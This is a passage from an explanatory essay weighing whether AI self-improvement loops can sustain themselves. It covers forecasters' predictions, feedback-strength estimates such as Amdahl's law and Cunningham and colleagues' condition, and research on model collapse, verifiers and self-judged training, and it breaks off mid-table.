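- Come up, on their own, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting and relevant as those people produce.
- Do insightful science on their own.
- Perform as well as the models of the time after training on 300 times less data.

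He had made the list in an earlier discussion and repeated it in July 2025. On reflection, he thought 1,000 or 3,000 would have been better than 300. He meant that no model could match the leading ones after training on only ten times as many books as a well-read person reads by age 40. Someone who reads a book a week from age ten to 40 finishes about 1,560 books. At 130,000 tokens each, that is roughly 200 million tokens, and ten times that is 2 billion. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, roughly 7,500 times as many, so by this rough calculation even 3,000 is too low.

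Demski responded to the third prediction by citing the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as much language as a person learns from. By adjusting the design and training on the same data more times, entrants reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Demski had thought this impossible for the type of network that language models use, and he argued that a company with its budget would get much further with the approach. Benson-Tilsen replied that the resulting models were still much worse than current ones, and he regarded data efficiency as a side issue. That may be true for a loop with endless checkable exercises, but data efficiency matters more for new concepts, because a concept that nobody has used yet has few or no examples.

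Benson-Tilsen puts the chance of general intelligence by 2030 at under 4% from the leading companies' current work, and usually at 0.5% or 1% overall. Uncertainty alone would not produce estimates this low. Someone who knew only that general intelligence would arrive within 50 years, and spread their probability evenly, would give the first five years 10%. His figures also depend on his belief that the missing ideas come very rarely and that few people are looking for them. He has said that 2037 is more likely than 2027, partly because researchers may return to basic questions once larger training runs stop producing gains.

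### Wyeth's claim of zero insights

In 2025 the AI researcher Cole Wyeth made the simpler and more testable claim that language models had memorised more than any person could, yet had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any area of science. Demski asked readers for counterexamples and offered one he had heard second-hand. A chemist stuck on one step of a synthesis asked a language model for help, and it explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change that worked. The chemist later searched for the idea and could not find it anywhere. Wyeth could reply that models make many suggestions and people retell only the ones that succeed.

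In another example, an AI "co-scientist" produced five hypotheses. One matched a result that the scientists had already confirmed but not yet published, and they thought another was worth investigating. A reader later found that the scientists had published a related finding earlier and included it in the system's instructions. The match is much less impressive because the system may have been given most of the answer.

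A mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez was a harder case. They credited language models with an interesting conjecture and a clearer proof than their own, but they had proved the result first and picked the good proof out of many bad ones. One participant in Demski's discussion argued that this is how mathematicians find ideas anyway. They think of five half-formed generalisations, reject four, discover that the fifth doesn't work either, and notice something useful along the way. On this view, if a model proposes and a person rejects, the insight belongs to both, and anyone who credits only the person will be surprised when a model takes over the remaining steps.

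That argument is relevant to loops because a loop only needs its model to be a good generator. It also shows why Wyeth's claim is hard to settle, since people chose the problem and filtered the results in all three cases. Demski reported in July 2025 that Wyeth had accepted one of the replies as a convincing example of innovation, though not an exciting one.

By then, Wyeth was putting more weight on models' inability to pursue goals over long periods. In a comment that appears to be his, he wrote that he would change his mind if time horizons on realistic software tasks passed 8 to 16 hours. METR's estimates have since reached that range. It is unclear whether they meet his condition, because a program can check the answers to most of METR's tasks, which may make them less realistic.

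### Patel's question

In April 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, raised a similar question. He asked why language models hadn't noticed connections between fields that lead to discoveries, when a fairly intelligent person who had memorised as much of human knowledge surely would. He may overestimate how readily people notice such connections. Farmers bred animals selectively for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace realised that nature could also select.

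Two months later Patel emphasised a different weakness, memory. A model often becomes more useful during a session as the user corrects it, then loses what it learned when the session ends. A commenter on the Benson-Tilsen dialogue used this to explain the lack of discoveries, arguing that people build large insights out of small ones, and a model that keeps forgetting the small ones never reaches the large ones. If this is right, a data loop supplies part of what is missing, because training writes earlier results into the weights.

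Benson-Tilsen considered this a common mistake, where someone finds one thing models lack and assumes nothing else is missing. He predicted that a model trained continuously by today's methods would still be slow to form new concepts and reshape old ones.

### Ruthenis's bear case

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Ruthenis predicted that no known way of improving language models would lead to general intelligence. He expected progress to continue but to have less and less to do with models becoming generally smarter. He thought reinforcement learning would make them reliable tools in some fixed settings, but that they would fail outside those settings. He guessed that the few missing insights would take another 5 to 15 years. Several readers gave his overall picture a 60% to 80% chance of being right.

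One of his reasons, which applies directly to self-improving loops, is that reinforcement learning on a model's reasoning is computationally practical only when correct reasoning is already close to what the model usually produces. A reader replied that "close" covers a wide range, since even a tiny language model starts to solve competition mathematics problems when it gets 10,000 attempts at each.

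He also argued that if language models had any seed of real autonomy, AutoGPT would have revealed it. AutoGPT was an early 2023 program that repeatedly prompted a model to pursue a goal, with poor results. Its failure is weaker evidence than he suggested, because small error rates compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. An early loop could therefore fail almost every time even if a moderate improvement in the model would be enough to make it work.

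Ruthenis called his forecast a baseline that he was not fully committed to, and he expected the alternatives to look much less likely by the end of 2025. He made an exception, saying he did not know what would follow if AI "solved" mathematics. The mathematical results of 2026 make that exception more important than it looked at the time.

### The dispute over *Connecting the Dots*

Demski's main experimental evidence that models can form concepts was *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. In one experiment, the researchers trained a language model further, using only distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. No single training example contained the answer. A distance of about 340 km from London, for instance, fits every point on a circle, and distances from several other cities are needed to narrow it down to Paris. The model could still state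 that the city was Paris and use that fact to answer other questions.

In another experiment, models trained only on individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. The models in the earlier function experiment could also compute the function's inverse. The model in the city experiment produced its result without examples in the prompt or step-by-step reasoning, so it must have combined the evidence during training.

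Demski took this as a sign that models combine scattered information into a picture of the world, which may include insights nobody wrote down. On this view, the model formed an idea of the unnamed city from the distances, much as a scientist infers a cause from measurements. Benson-Tilsen thought the models had only attached new labels to concepts they already had. Before the experiment, they had concepts of Paris, its location and a biased coin, and they could write functions.

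Both descriptions fit the results. Working out which known thing explains a set of observations is a large part of science, so the experiment is a fair answer to the complaint that models never connect separate facts. But it can't show whether a model could form a concept missing from its training data, because the researchers used answers that people already knew. Demski acknowledged that this made the setup artificial. A version of the angular momentum experiment would test whether a model could form such a concept. By the end of the dialogue, Demski suspected that the two of them disagreed less about the paper than about the word "creative".

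### Whether "creativity" keeps moving

Demski worried that sceptics define creativity as whatever AI cannot yet do. He compared this to the god of the gaps, the habit of crediting God with whatever science hasn't explained. Once a model solves a problem, a critic can call the solution obvious, because no agreed standard separates innovation from the use of existing knowledge. He admitted that the opposite mistake is also possible, since a very literal definition would make a calculator creative when it multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before.

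He preferred to talk about more specific abilities that come in degrees. Models could already, to a limited extent, combine learned concepts in useful new ways, and he expected larger models to do it better. He was less sure they could form new concepts while working in an unfamiliar subject, and thought that would depend more on deliberate changes to how they are built and trained. Benson-Tilsen thinks a loop will stop improving because it lacks this second ability.

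Benson-Tilsen made his predictions in advance, which partly defends him against the charge. Some time after December 2025, a commenter asked Benson-Tilsen whether he had changed his mind now that AI had solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He replied, "Very little / hard to evaluate", and pointed out that proving something new is a much broader category than inventing a concept that mathematicians find interesting. That distinction is consistent with his list.

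But he added that a system not much closer to general intelligence might be able to produce even some interesting new concepts. That makes his first prediction a weaker test, because it could be wrong and most of his view could still be right. He did say he would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began taking many concepts directly from models' reasoning and building further theory on them.

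### Gwern's daydreaming loop

Gwern Branwen accepted in 2025 that language models had produced no real breakthrough, but suggested that they might lack a process and not a capacity. People's minds wander when they have nothing particular to do, and an idea sometimes appears hours after they stopped working on a problem. A language model computes only when someone prompts it, and its weights don't change afterwards. Gwern proposed adding a background process:

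1. A program draws two concepts at random from the system's memory.
2. A generator model looks for a link between them that isn't obvious.
3. A critic model judges whether the link is valuable.
4. The program stores the good ideas in memory, where later rounds can combine them with others.

This would be expensive because most pairs lead nowhere. Gwern guessed from the human example that the background search might take up to 20 times as much computing as a model's ordinary work. Few customers would pay for that much computing to get an occasional new idea, so he expected companies to run such systems mainly to make training data for cheaper models. Competitors would find the results hard to copy, since they wouldn't know which questions to ask.

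A million concepts form about 500 billion pairs. At 1,000 tokens per pair and $10 per million tokens, trying every pair once would cost about $5 billion, which a large company could afford. Trying every group of three would cost more than $1,000 trillion, so finding ideas that join three distant concepts requires either a better method than random choice or intermediate ideas that the program has already stored. The critic would also have to be very accurate, because valuable pairs are rare and even a small error rate would let through far more worthless ideas than good ones. A proof checker could reject false proofs, but no program can reliably judge which new definitions are worth having.

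The proposal answers Patel's question better than Benson-Tilsen's objection. Patel asked why models don't notice connections between things they know, and a daydreaming loop would search for those connections. Benson-Tilsen would still ask whether combining existing concepts can produce a new kind of concept. Gwern's reply is the fourth step, in which stored ideas become material for later combinations. If the useful links can include new abstractions, repeated rounds may move the system steadily further from its training data. Otherwise, the loop will explore the consequences of what people already know, which would be valuable but limited.

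### Trying again after failures

Demski's reply to Mateusz Bagiński, that AI researchers can keep trying after each failure, also applies to a loop that hasn't yet found the concept it needs. In the comments on the Benson-Tilsen dialogue, Bagiński said that persistence might not be enough if one underlying cause keeps producing new weaknesses in language models. Persistence will eventually work if researchers can combine the fixes for individual weaknesses into something that covers the rest. Otherwise, new weaknesses will keep appearing, and removing the cause may take more time and money than anyone has. Demski thought that fixing enough of the weaknesses could reveal the pattern behind them.

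The history of language models gives his side some support. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, participants cut the training time by a factor of 15 using 21 innovations, each of which removed about 12% of the remaining time on average. The innovations changed almost every part of the model and its training, and no single idea was decisive. But participants in such a contest can quickly measure every change against a fixed target. In the discussion of *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis argued that major inventions don't happen this way, since nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages.

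## The case that the loop works but does not sustain itself

A self-improving loop can slow down even if its models always find something to improve. Suppose a limited model makes real improvements to its successor, which does the same for the next model. If each round makes the next only slightly easier while the remaining improvements get harder to find, the gains shrink until they stop mattering. After that, progress depends on how fast people add researchers, chips and data.

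People who take this view can accept most of the case that a limited model can drive the loop. AlphaEvolve has already slightly reduced the time it takes to train Google's models, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes coding agents that now write whole files for the company's developers. The dispute is about whether such gains can keep producing further gains.

### The work that stays slow

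Suppose AI makes 80% of research work 20 times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 4 days for the faster part and 20 for the rest. Research therefore runs 100/24, or about 4.2, times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the 20 days would remain, so the total can never exceed 5 times. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If s is the unchanged share and everything else runs f times faster,

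speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/f).

| Share of work unchanged | Rest runs 20 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 4.2 times | 5 times |
| 10% | 6.9 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 10.3 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 16.8 times | 100 times |

The formula assumes that the list of tasks stays the same. In practice, researchers who can get code with almost no effort might build ten versions of a system and skip the long meeting about which one to build. That would remove some of the slow work, so the formula would underestimate the speed of research. It could also overestimate the speed if people have to spend time reviewing what the AI wrote. The formula also covers research with only one particular model, and leaves out whether that research produces a better model, which could then take over more of the slow work.

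### Gains that lead to further gains

A different calculation deals with the feedback. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI helps research enough to produce a further 5%, which produces 2.5%, and so on. Each gain is k times the one before, with k = 0.5, and the total is

first gain / (1 − k) = 10% / 0.5 = 20%.

At k = 0.9 the same start adds up to 100%. At k = 1 every round adds another 10% and the total has no limit, while above 1 the rounds themselves get bigger. (Adding percentages ignores compounding, which makes little difference while the gains are small.)

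*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) works out a similar quantity, a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements amplify themselves when this number exceeds 1. That threshold need not correspond to a particular level of model ability, so a limited model in a well-designed loop could reach it before a more capable model in a poorly designed one. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a loop has passed 1, because progress can be rapid below 1 if other things are driving it, and a loop can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

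The calculation treats k as a constant, although better models may raise it and the exhaustion of easy ideas may lower it. It also leaves out how long each round takes. With k = 1, the gain is 10 percentage points a year if a round takes a year, and 120 if it takes a month. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) argues that forecasters have neglected this "generation time". He also finds that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at any finite date. For example, a quantity that grows 10% in the first year, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on will eventually overtake any exponential, but it stays finite in every year.

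### An estimate of the feedback

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate whether the loop sustains itself in practice. They modeled algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a language model of a given ability. For example, the computing power needed to match GPT-2's performance at predicting text fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

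Algorithmic efficiency affects its own growth in two ways. Past discoveries make new ones easier or, more often, harder. Better algorithms also produce more capable models, which help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this second effect the core feedback loop. They count acceleration as self-sustaining only if it continues without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. On this definition, Good was wrong to say that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Even if AI did all the research, progress could slow because new ideas were getting harder to find.

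The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- The return to research, which is how many times algorithmic efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of about 1.
- The response of ability to algorithmic efficiency. Ability here means the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The estimate is 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
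- The response of research effort to ability, which is the increase in effective research effort from one more point on the index. Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence for this one, so they solved for the value it would need. It is 1/6.5, or about 15%.

One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The loop would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made the company's research 15% more productive.

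To see whether it does, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower when it came out in February 2025. Studies at the time had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as fast with AI, which works out to roughly 9% per point over the 16 points. A self-sustaining loop would have needed a speed-up of around tenfold over the same period. In the earlier calculation, this makes k equal to 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or just under 0.6. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency would then lead to further gains, but these would stop at roughly a fivefold improvement in total.

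Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loops are "not currently strong enough" but appear to be strengthening. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make k even lower. But the result also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, estimates of which vary widely. The table shows what their formula gives for several of the estimates they list, keeping the 9% figure and the assumption that research effort triples each year.

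| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | pretraining, small models | 0.4 | 42% | 0.2 |
| 2.5 times | pretraining, largest models | 0.8 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3 times | pretraining | 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 3.5 times | all stages of training | 1.1 | 13% | 0.7 |
| 10 times | all stages of training | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

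Under the fastest estimate, the loop would already sustain itself. But if the staff are working twice as fast rather than four times as fast, k in that row drops to about 0.6. In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors described the calibration as "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Acceleration in narrow abilities

The calculation is consistent with the argument from *AI 2027* that only the abilities used in AI research have to advance. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" ability, which helps improve algorithms, from "broad" ability, which produces economic output. Only narrow ability appears in the condition. Broad ability might lag behind, for example because it depends on data that better algorithms can't replace.

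They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would show up mainly where results are easy to check, as in software, mathematics and games. It might also spread, because a system built to raise benchmark scores could find an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help with nearly everything.

Even a narrow acceleration might be brief. Suppose training a model requires two kinds of computation, and AI reduces the amount needed for only one of them. Once that part needs almost no computation, the other part determines the total. This is the same bottleneck calculation, applied to algorithms instead of research tasks. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If code already gets half the possible performance out of a chip, researchers can at most double its performance. So k could rise above 1 for a while and then fall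 back, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

### Naam's estimate and Anthropic's test

The futurist Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), where he estimated that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. That implies a current k of about 0.1 to 0.2. With k in that range, a first gain of 10% would grow to between 11% and 12.5%.

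A lower estimate of how much AI helps gives a similar figure. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If that speed-up came from the same 16 index points, k would be between 0.14 and 0.28, and the loop would have to be roughly four to seven times stronger to sustain itself. Naam also expects AI to keep improving extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

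Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the wider argument. Naam argues that returns are diminishing, that each further advance costs more and that no acceleration is visible. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas do find that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has also cost more research money. They conclude from their own model that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

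Evidence of acceleration has grown since Naam wrote. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI amounts to a lasting doubling of the pace of progress. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross this threshold and was not close to replacing the company's research staff. Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* reports that later that year the company acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025.

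That is close to METR's November estimate of 1.9 times for the company's benchmark scores. Smith quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, a little short of the threshold. Outsiders can't check this because METR used Anthropic's internal index of ability and unpublished data.

METR's result weakens Naam's point about the lack of acceleration, but it doesn't address diminishing returns. A loop that can't sustain itself could still double the pace. If outside inputs would produce 10% growth a year on their own, steady feedback with k = 0.5 would raise that to 20%, but the growth would stop when the outside inputs stopped growing.

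### The case for a self-sustaining loop

Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, have argued since 2025 that fully automating AI research could set off a "software intelligence explosion". In this scenario, AI systems improve algorithms and data so quickly that progress accelerates even on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models how far it might go. The model depends on the initial speed-up from fully automated research, the returns to that research, how much room software has left to improve, and how much is lost when many AI researchers work in parallel.

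The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. It corresponds to the return to research in the earlier condition. While people do the research, r = 1 isn't enough for runaway growth, because better software doesn't create more people. Once AI does all the research, doubling the quality of the software about doubles the research effort available on the same chips. In this simple case k equals r, and progress accelerates if r is above 1.

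Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long, and the process fades even though no human is slowing it down. The estimates of the return to research in the table above run from 0.4 to 2.1, so they are consistent with either outcome. They also come from a period when people did most of the work. Whatever r is now, it must eventually fall as software approaches its limits.

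Supporters of this view expect today's low values of k to rise, because the share of work that AI can't do keeps shrinking. In the bottleneck table, cutting the unchanged share from 20% to 10% doubles the maximum speed-up, and cutting it from 2% to 1% also doubles it. A loop could look weak for years, then strengthen quickly as the last slow tasks disappear. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the feedback probably rises with ability, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

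Dwarkesh Patel asked in 2025 why models had made no discoveries, but he has since become more optimistic. Smith quotes him arguing that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics models have suddenly become so good at, with many easy gains open to anyone persistent enough. His comparison is strongest for work that can be checked quickly and reliably. If the slow 20% is mostly deciding which expensive experiments to run, it may shrink much later than the rest.

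### When computing power is scarce

Much of AI research consists of waiting for experiments to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

If 40 of the 80 days that AI was expected to speed up in the 100-day project are spent waiting for chips, AI can shorten only the other 40. It cuts those to two days, so the project takes 62 days. Research then runs 1.6 times as fast, rather than 4.2 times as in the original calculation.

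Scarce computing power also lowers k. Quadrupling what researchers get done quadruples research only if nothing else limits them. Researchers' pay has made up about a third of the cost of training models, according to another estimate in Cunningham and colleagues. In a standard economic model where an input's share of spending measures its contribution, four times the labour with the same computing power gives 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, times the research. Research then rises by 3% per index point instead of 9%, and k falls to about 0.2. If computing power and thinking are poor substitutes, k falls further as thinking becomes plentiful. One attempt to measure how well one substitutes for the other was inconclusive.

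Better algorithms can offset some of this, since they let the same chips run more experiments. But this helps less if researchers have to test ideas on models close to full size. Some improvements also help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which ability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developers get more chips.

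The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so the stock of chips is not fixed. If income from AI pays for that growth, the growth becomes another part of the loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues argue in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that abundant AI could greatly boost technology and production across the economy. The extra income could then pay for more chips and data.

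Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to cover this. They add together one number for the core loop, one for the money that flows into computing and data for training, and one for the money that flows into computing for research. The acceleration sustains itself if the total is more than 1, so a core loop of 0.6 would need only a little more than 0.4 from the other two combined. They left the two money flows out of their estimate because economic feedback is slower.

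AI companies already use their growing revenue to buy chips, although outside investors still pay for most of their spending. AI's effect on the wider economy is weak so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Building more data centres also depends on local consent, and opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026.

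## Whether a model can improve by judging its own answers

If a language model could judge its own answers well enough to learn from them, a loop would need only a supply of questions and could run in subjects where no program can check the result. Reports of success need careful reading because "self-improvement" often covers more than a model learning from its own judgments. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any repeated process that runs without continuous human supervision, even if the judgments come from a separate teacher model or verifier, which a closed loop does not have.

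### Training on unselected answers

Suppose a model answers a question many times and developers train it on every answer, right or wrong. Training adjusts the weights until the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, but these already match because the data came from the model. If the model is right 20% of the time, about 20% of the training answers are right, and the model that best predicts them is also right 20% of the time. With unlimited samples drawn at the model's natural randomness (a temperature of 1), training to convergence therefore leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

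Training a model on its own answers, sampled at a different temperature, changes the model but adds no information about which answers are good. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, makes one common mistake 40% of the time, and makes three other mistakes 10% of the time each. If each round of training uses whole answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, the right answer's share rises to 32% after the first round, then falls to 24% and 9% over the next two, while the common mistake's share reaches 91%. If the right answer had been the most common one, the same procedure would have looked like rapid improvement.

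Training on a limited number of samples also changes the model. An answer that the model gives once in 1,000 attempts will be missing from about 37% of samples of 1,000 answers. A model fitted exactly to such a sample would stop giving that answer, and later rounds of the same training could not bring it back. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes what happens when each generation of a model learns from the output of the one before. In this process, known as model collapse, rare material disappears first, errors build up, and the output eventually bears little resemblance to the original data.

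Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that model collapse depends on discarding earlier data. Models trained on the original data together with everything generated since did not collapse. If each round adds as much text as the original set contained, the newest text is half of the total after one round and a tenth after nine, so each round's errors have less effect than those of the round before. For a simple linear model, they proved that the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value if the data accumulates, but grows without limit if each round's data replaces the old.

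Neither result settles what a self-improving loop can do, because in both cases the generated data went into training unfiltered. Keeping the original data protects what the model knows but doesn't identify which of its own answers are right, which a verifier can do. With a good enough verifier, a system can improve by training only on its own output, as AlphaZero did by using the rules of the game to determine who had won. It is still unclear whether a language model's own judgment is good enough to serve as the verifier.

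### What selection adds

Suppose developers keep only the answers that a verifier accepts and train the model on those until its probabilities match them. Then

new probability of an answer = old probability × chance of acceptance / share of all answers accepted.

If a model is right 20% of the time and its verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, then out of 100 answers, 18 of the 20 right ones pass, and so do 24 of the 80 wrong ones. The next model trains on these 42 answers, of which 18 (43%) are right, so it is right 43% of the time. A second round with the same verifier raises the figure to 69%, and a third to 87%.

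Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by the verifier's acceptance rate for right answers divided by its rate for wrong ones, which here is 0.9/0.3, or 3. The odds go from 1:4 to 3:4 after one round and 9:4 after two. If the verifier instead accepts 95% of wrong answers, the multiplier is slightly below 1, and one round lowers the model's accuracy from 20% to about 19%. Ten rounds would lower it to about 13%.

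A poor verifier can still be useful, as long as it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Its overall accuracy can be misleading. The verifier in the first example judges 74% of answers correctly. A verifier that rejected everything would judge 80% correctly, because 80% of the answers are wrong, but it would leave nothing to train on.

The formula applies to each answer separately, so an average acceptance rate can hide a problem. Suppose 80% of the model's answers are wrong, but the verifier always accepts one tempting mistake, which makes up 10% of all answers, and accepts the other wrong answers 20% of the time. It still accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, but the result is very different.

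| Rounds of training | Right answer | Tempting mistake | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 1 | 43% | 24% | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 34% | 10% |
| 3 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| 10 | 41% | 59% | 0% |

The first round matches that of the earlier example. Accuracy then levels off and starts to fall, although the verifier hasn't changed. This happens because the loop has removed the mistakes the verifier can detect and is now spreading the one it can't. These figures are invented, but the situation is likely in a closed loop, since the misunderstanding that leads a model to a wrong answer can also lead it to accept that answer.

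### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the generation-verification gap, which measures how much a model's judgments improve the average quality of its answers. The gap is the average quality after the model's judgments are used to select or reweight the answers, minus the average quality before. In the first example above, it is 43% minus 20%, or 23 percentage points. The gap depends on the answers as well as the judge. If a model always gets a question right, or always gets it wrong, the gap for that question is zero even with a perfect judge.

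People usually expect a gap because checking an answer often takes less work than finding one. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still confirm that a completed one follows the rules. But *Mind the Gap* reports no gap for the smallest models, and none for most models on information retrieval, where answering depends on knowing a fact and requires little reasoning. Where a gap did exist, repeated training on the selected answers closed it within a handful of rounds, so in those experiments a model could improve only a limited amount by judging its own answers.

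In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. At each stage they tested whether a model could state the fact and whether it could recognise a correct statement of it. The models learned to recognise facts before they could state them, and recognition also survived better when training moved on to unrelated facts. With enough repetition, most models learned to do both, and the gap closed.

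A loop might recover facts that a model has half learned or half forgotten, but it could not supply facts the model had never encountered. In tests on winning lottery numbers, which few texts repeat, leading commercial models did not become fully reliable at both stating and recognising the numbers for any year from 2002 to 2024. This may be why Song and colleagues found so little to gain on information retrieval, since a gap between stating and recognising appears only for facts that a model partly knows.

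In one experiment, researchers replaced a fact in the training data with an updated one. The models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. Nothing in the data indicated that the old answer was now wrong. A model that judged its own answers this way would let outdated ones into its training data.

### Sharpening

If a loop brings in no outside information, any improvement must come from something the model already had. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains this improvement in terms of computation. A model can quickly calculate the probability it assigns to any finished answer. Finding the most probable answer is much harder because there are far too many to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens each. A model may therefore rate an answer highly and still almost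 never produce it.

Sharpening closes this gap. The model produces N answers to a question and scores each one, and developers then train it on the highest-scoring answer, which is a form of distillation. In the simplest version, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer. Huang and colleagues tested the selection step on seven models and six tasks. Choosing the most probable of 50 answers often beat the standard method of taking the most probable token at each step, and in several cases they also trained the improvement into the model.

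This works only if the answers a model rates highly tend to be right. Huang and colleagues found that one small model assigned noticeably higher probabilities to correct answers than to incorrect ones on a set of competition mathematics problems. But on the question with the popular mistake, sharpening by probability would make the model more certain of the mistake.

The model also has to produce its best answers often enough for sampling to find them, a condition that Huang and colleagues call coverage. They proved that, with enough coverage, training on selected answers does as well in the worst case as any method of this kind can. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can work with less coverage. It can find answers that plain sampling would miss, but its target is still the answers the original model rates highest.

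Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, tried to predict where such training stops. They compare a model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers with its lower uncertainty about the answers that it selects as best. In their equations, the difference between the two drives the training. Ordinary answers improve at a rate α times this driving force, and selected answers at a slower rate, β times the same force. Ordinary answers therefore catch up, the force weakens, and progress levels off along an exponential curve. The total improvement is

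part of the gap that closes / (1 − β/α).

This is the same sum as the one for AI research gains that lead to further gains, with β/α in place of k. If selected answers improve half as fast as ordinary ones, the total improvement is twice the part of the gap that closes. If they improved equally fast, the gap would never close and improvement would have no limit. So whether a closed loop stops depends on whether the model's judgment keeps up with its answers.

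Sun and colleagues assume that it doesn't, so their equations already include the levelling off, and the experiments can only test how well the curve fits. It fits closely over ten rounds of training on several small models. However, the curve describes uncertainty, and a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate. Accuracy also rose, for example from 30% to 45% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini on mathematics problems, but the model had trained on those problems. In another comparison, of versions of a one-billion-weight model at different stages of development, the version that had already gone through reinforcement learning improved most slowly. Today's leading models have all had a lot of reinforcement learning, so they may have less to gain this way.

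### A comparison with correct answers

A closed loop's gain is more informative when compared with the gain from the same training with correct answers. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each puzzle describes people who are either knights, who always tell the truth, or knaves, who always lie, and the solver has to work out which is which. For example, if A says that B is a knave and B says that both are knights, then A is a knight and B is a knave. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, and adding people makes a puzzle harder.

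The models were Google's Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion weights. For each puzzle, a model wrote eight answers and judged each of them 16 times. The researchers counted the answers it mostly accepted as right and those it mostly rejected as wrong, and discarded the rest. Training then made the accepted answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. The comparison runs used the true solutions instead of the model's judgments. Most of the training used puzzles with two or three people, while the test puzzles had between two and eight.

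The table pairs each closed-loop result with the closest matching labelled run. The last column shows the closed loop's gain as a share of the gain from correct labels.

| Model and method | Before training | Own judgments | Correct labels | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
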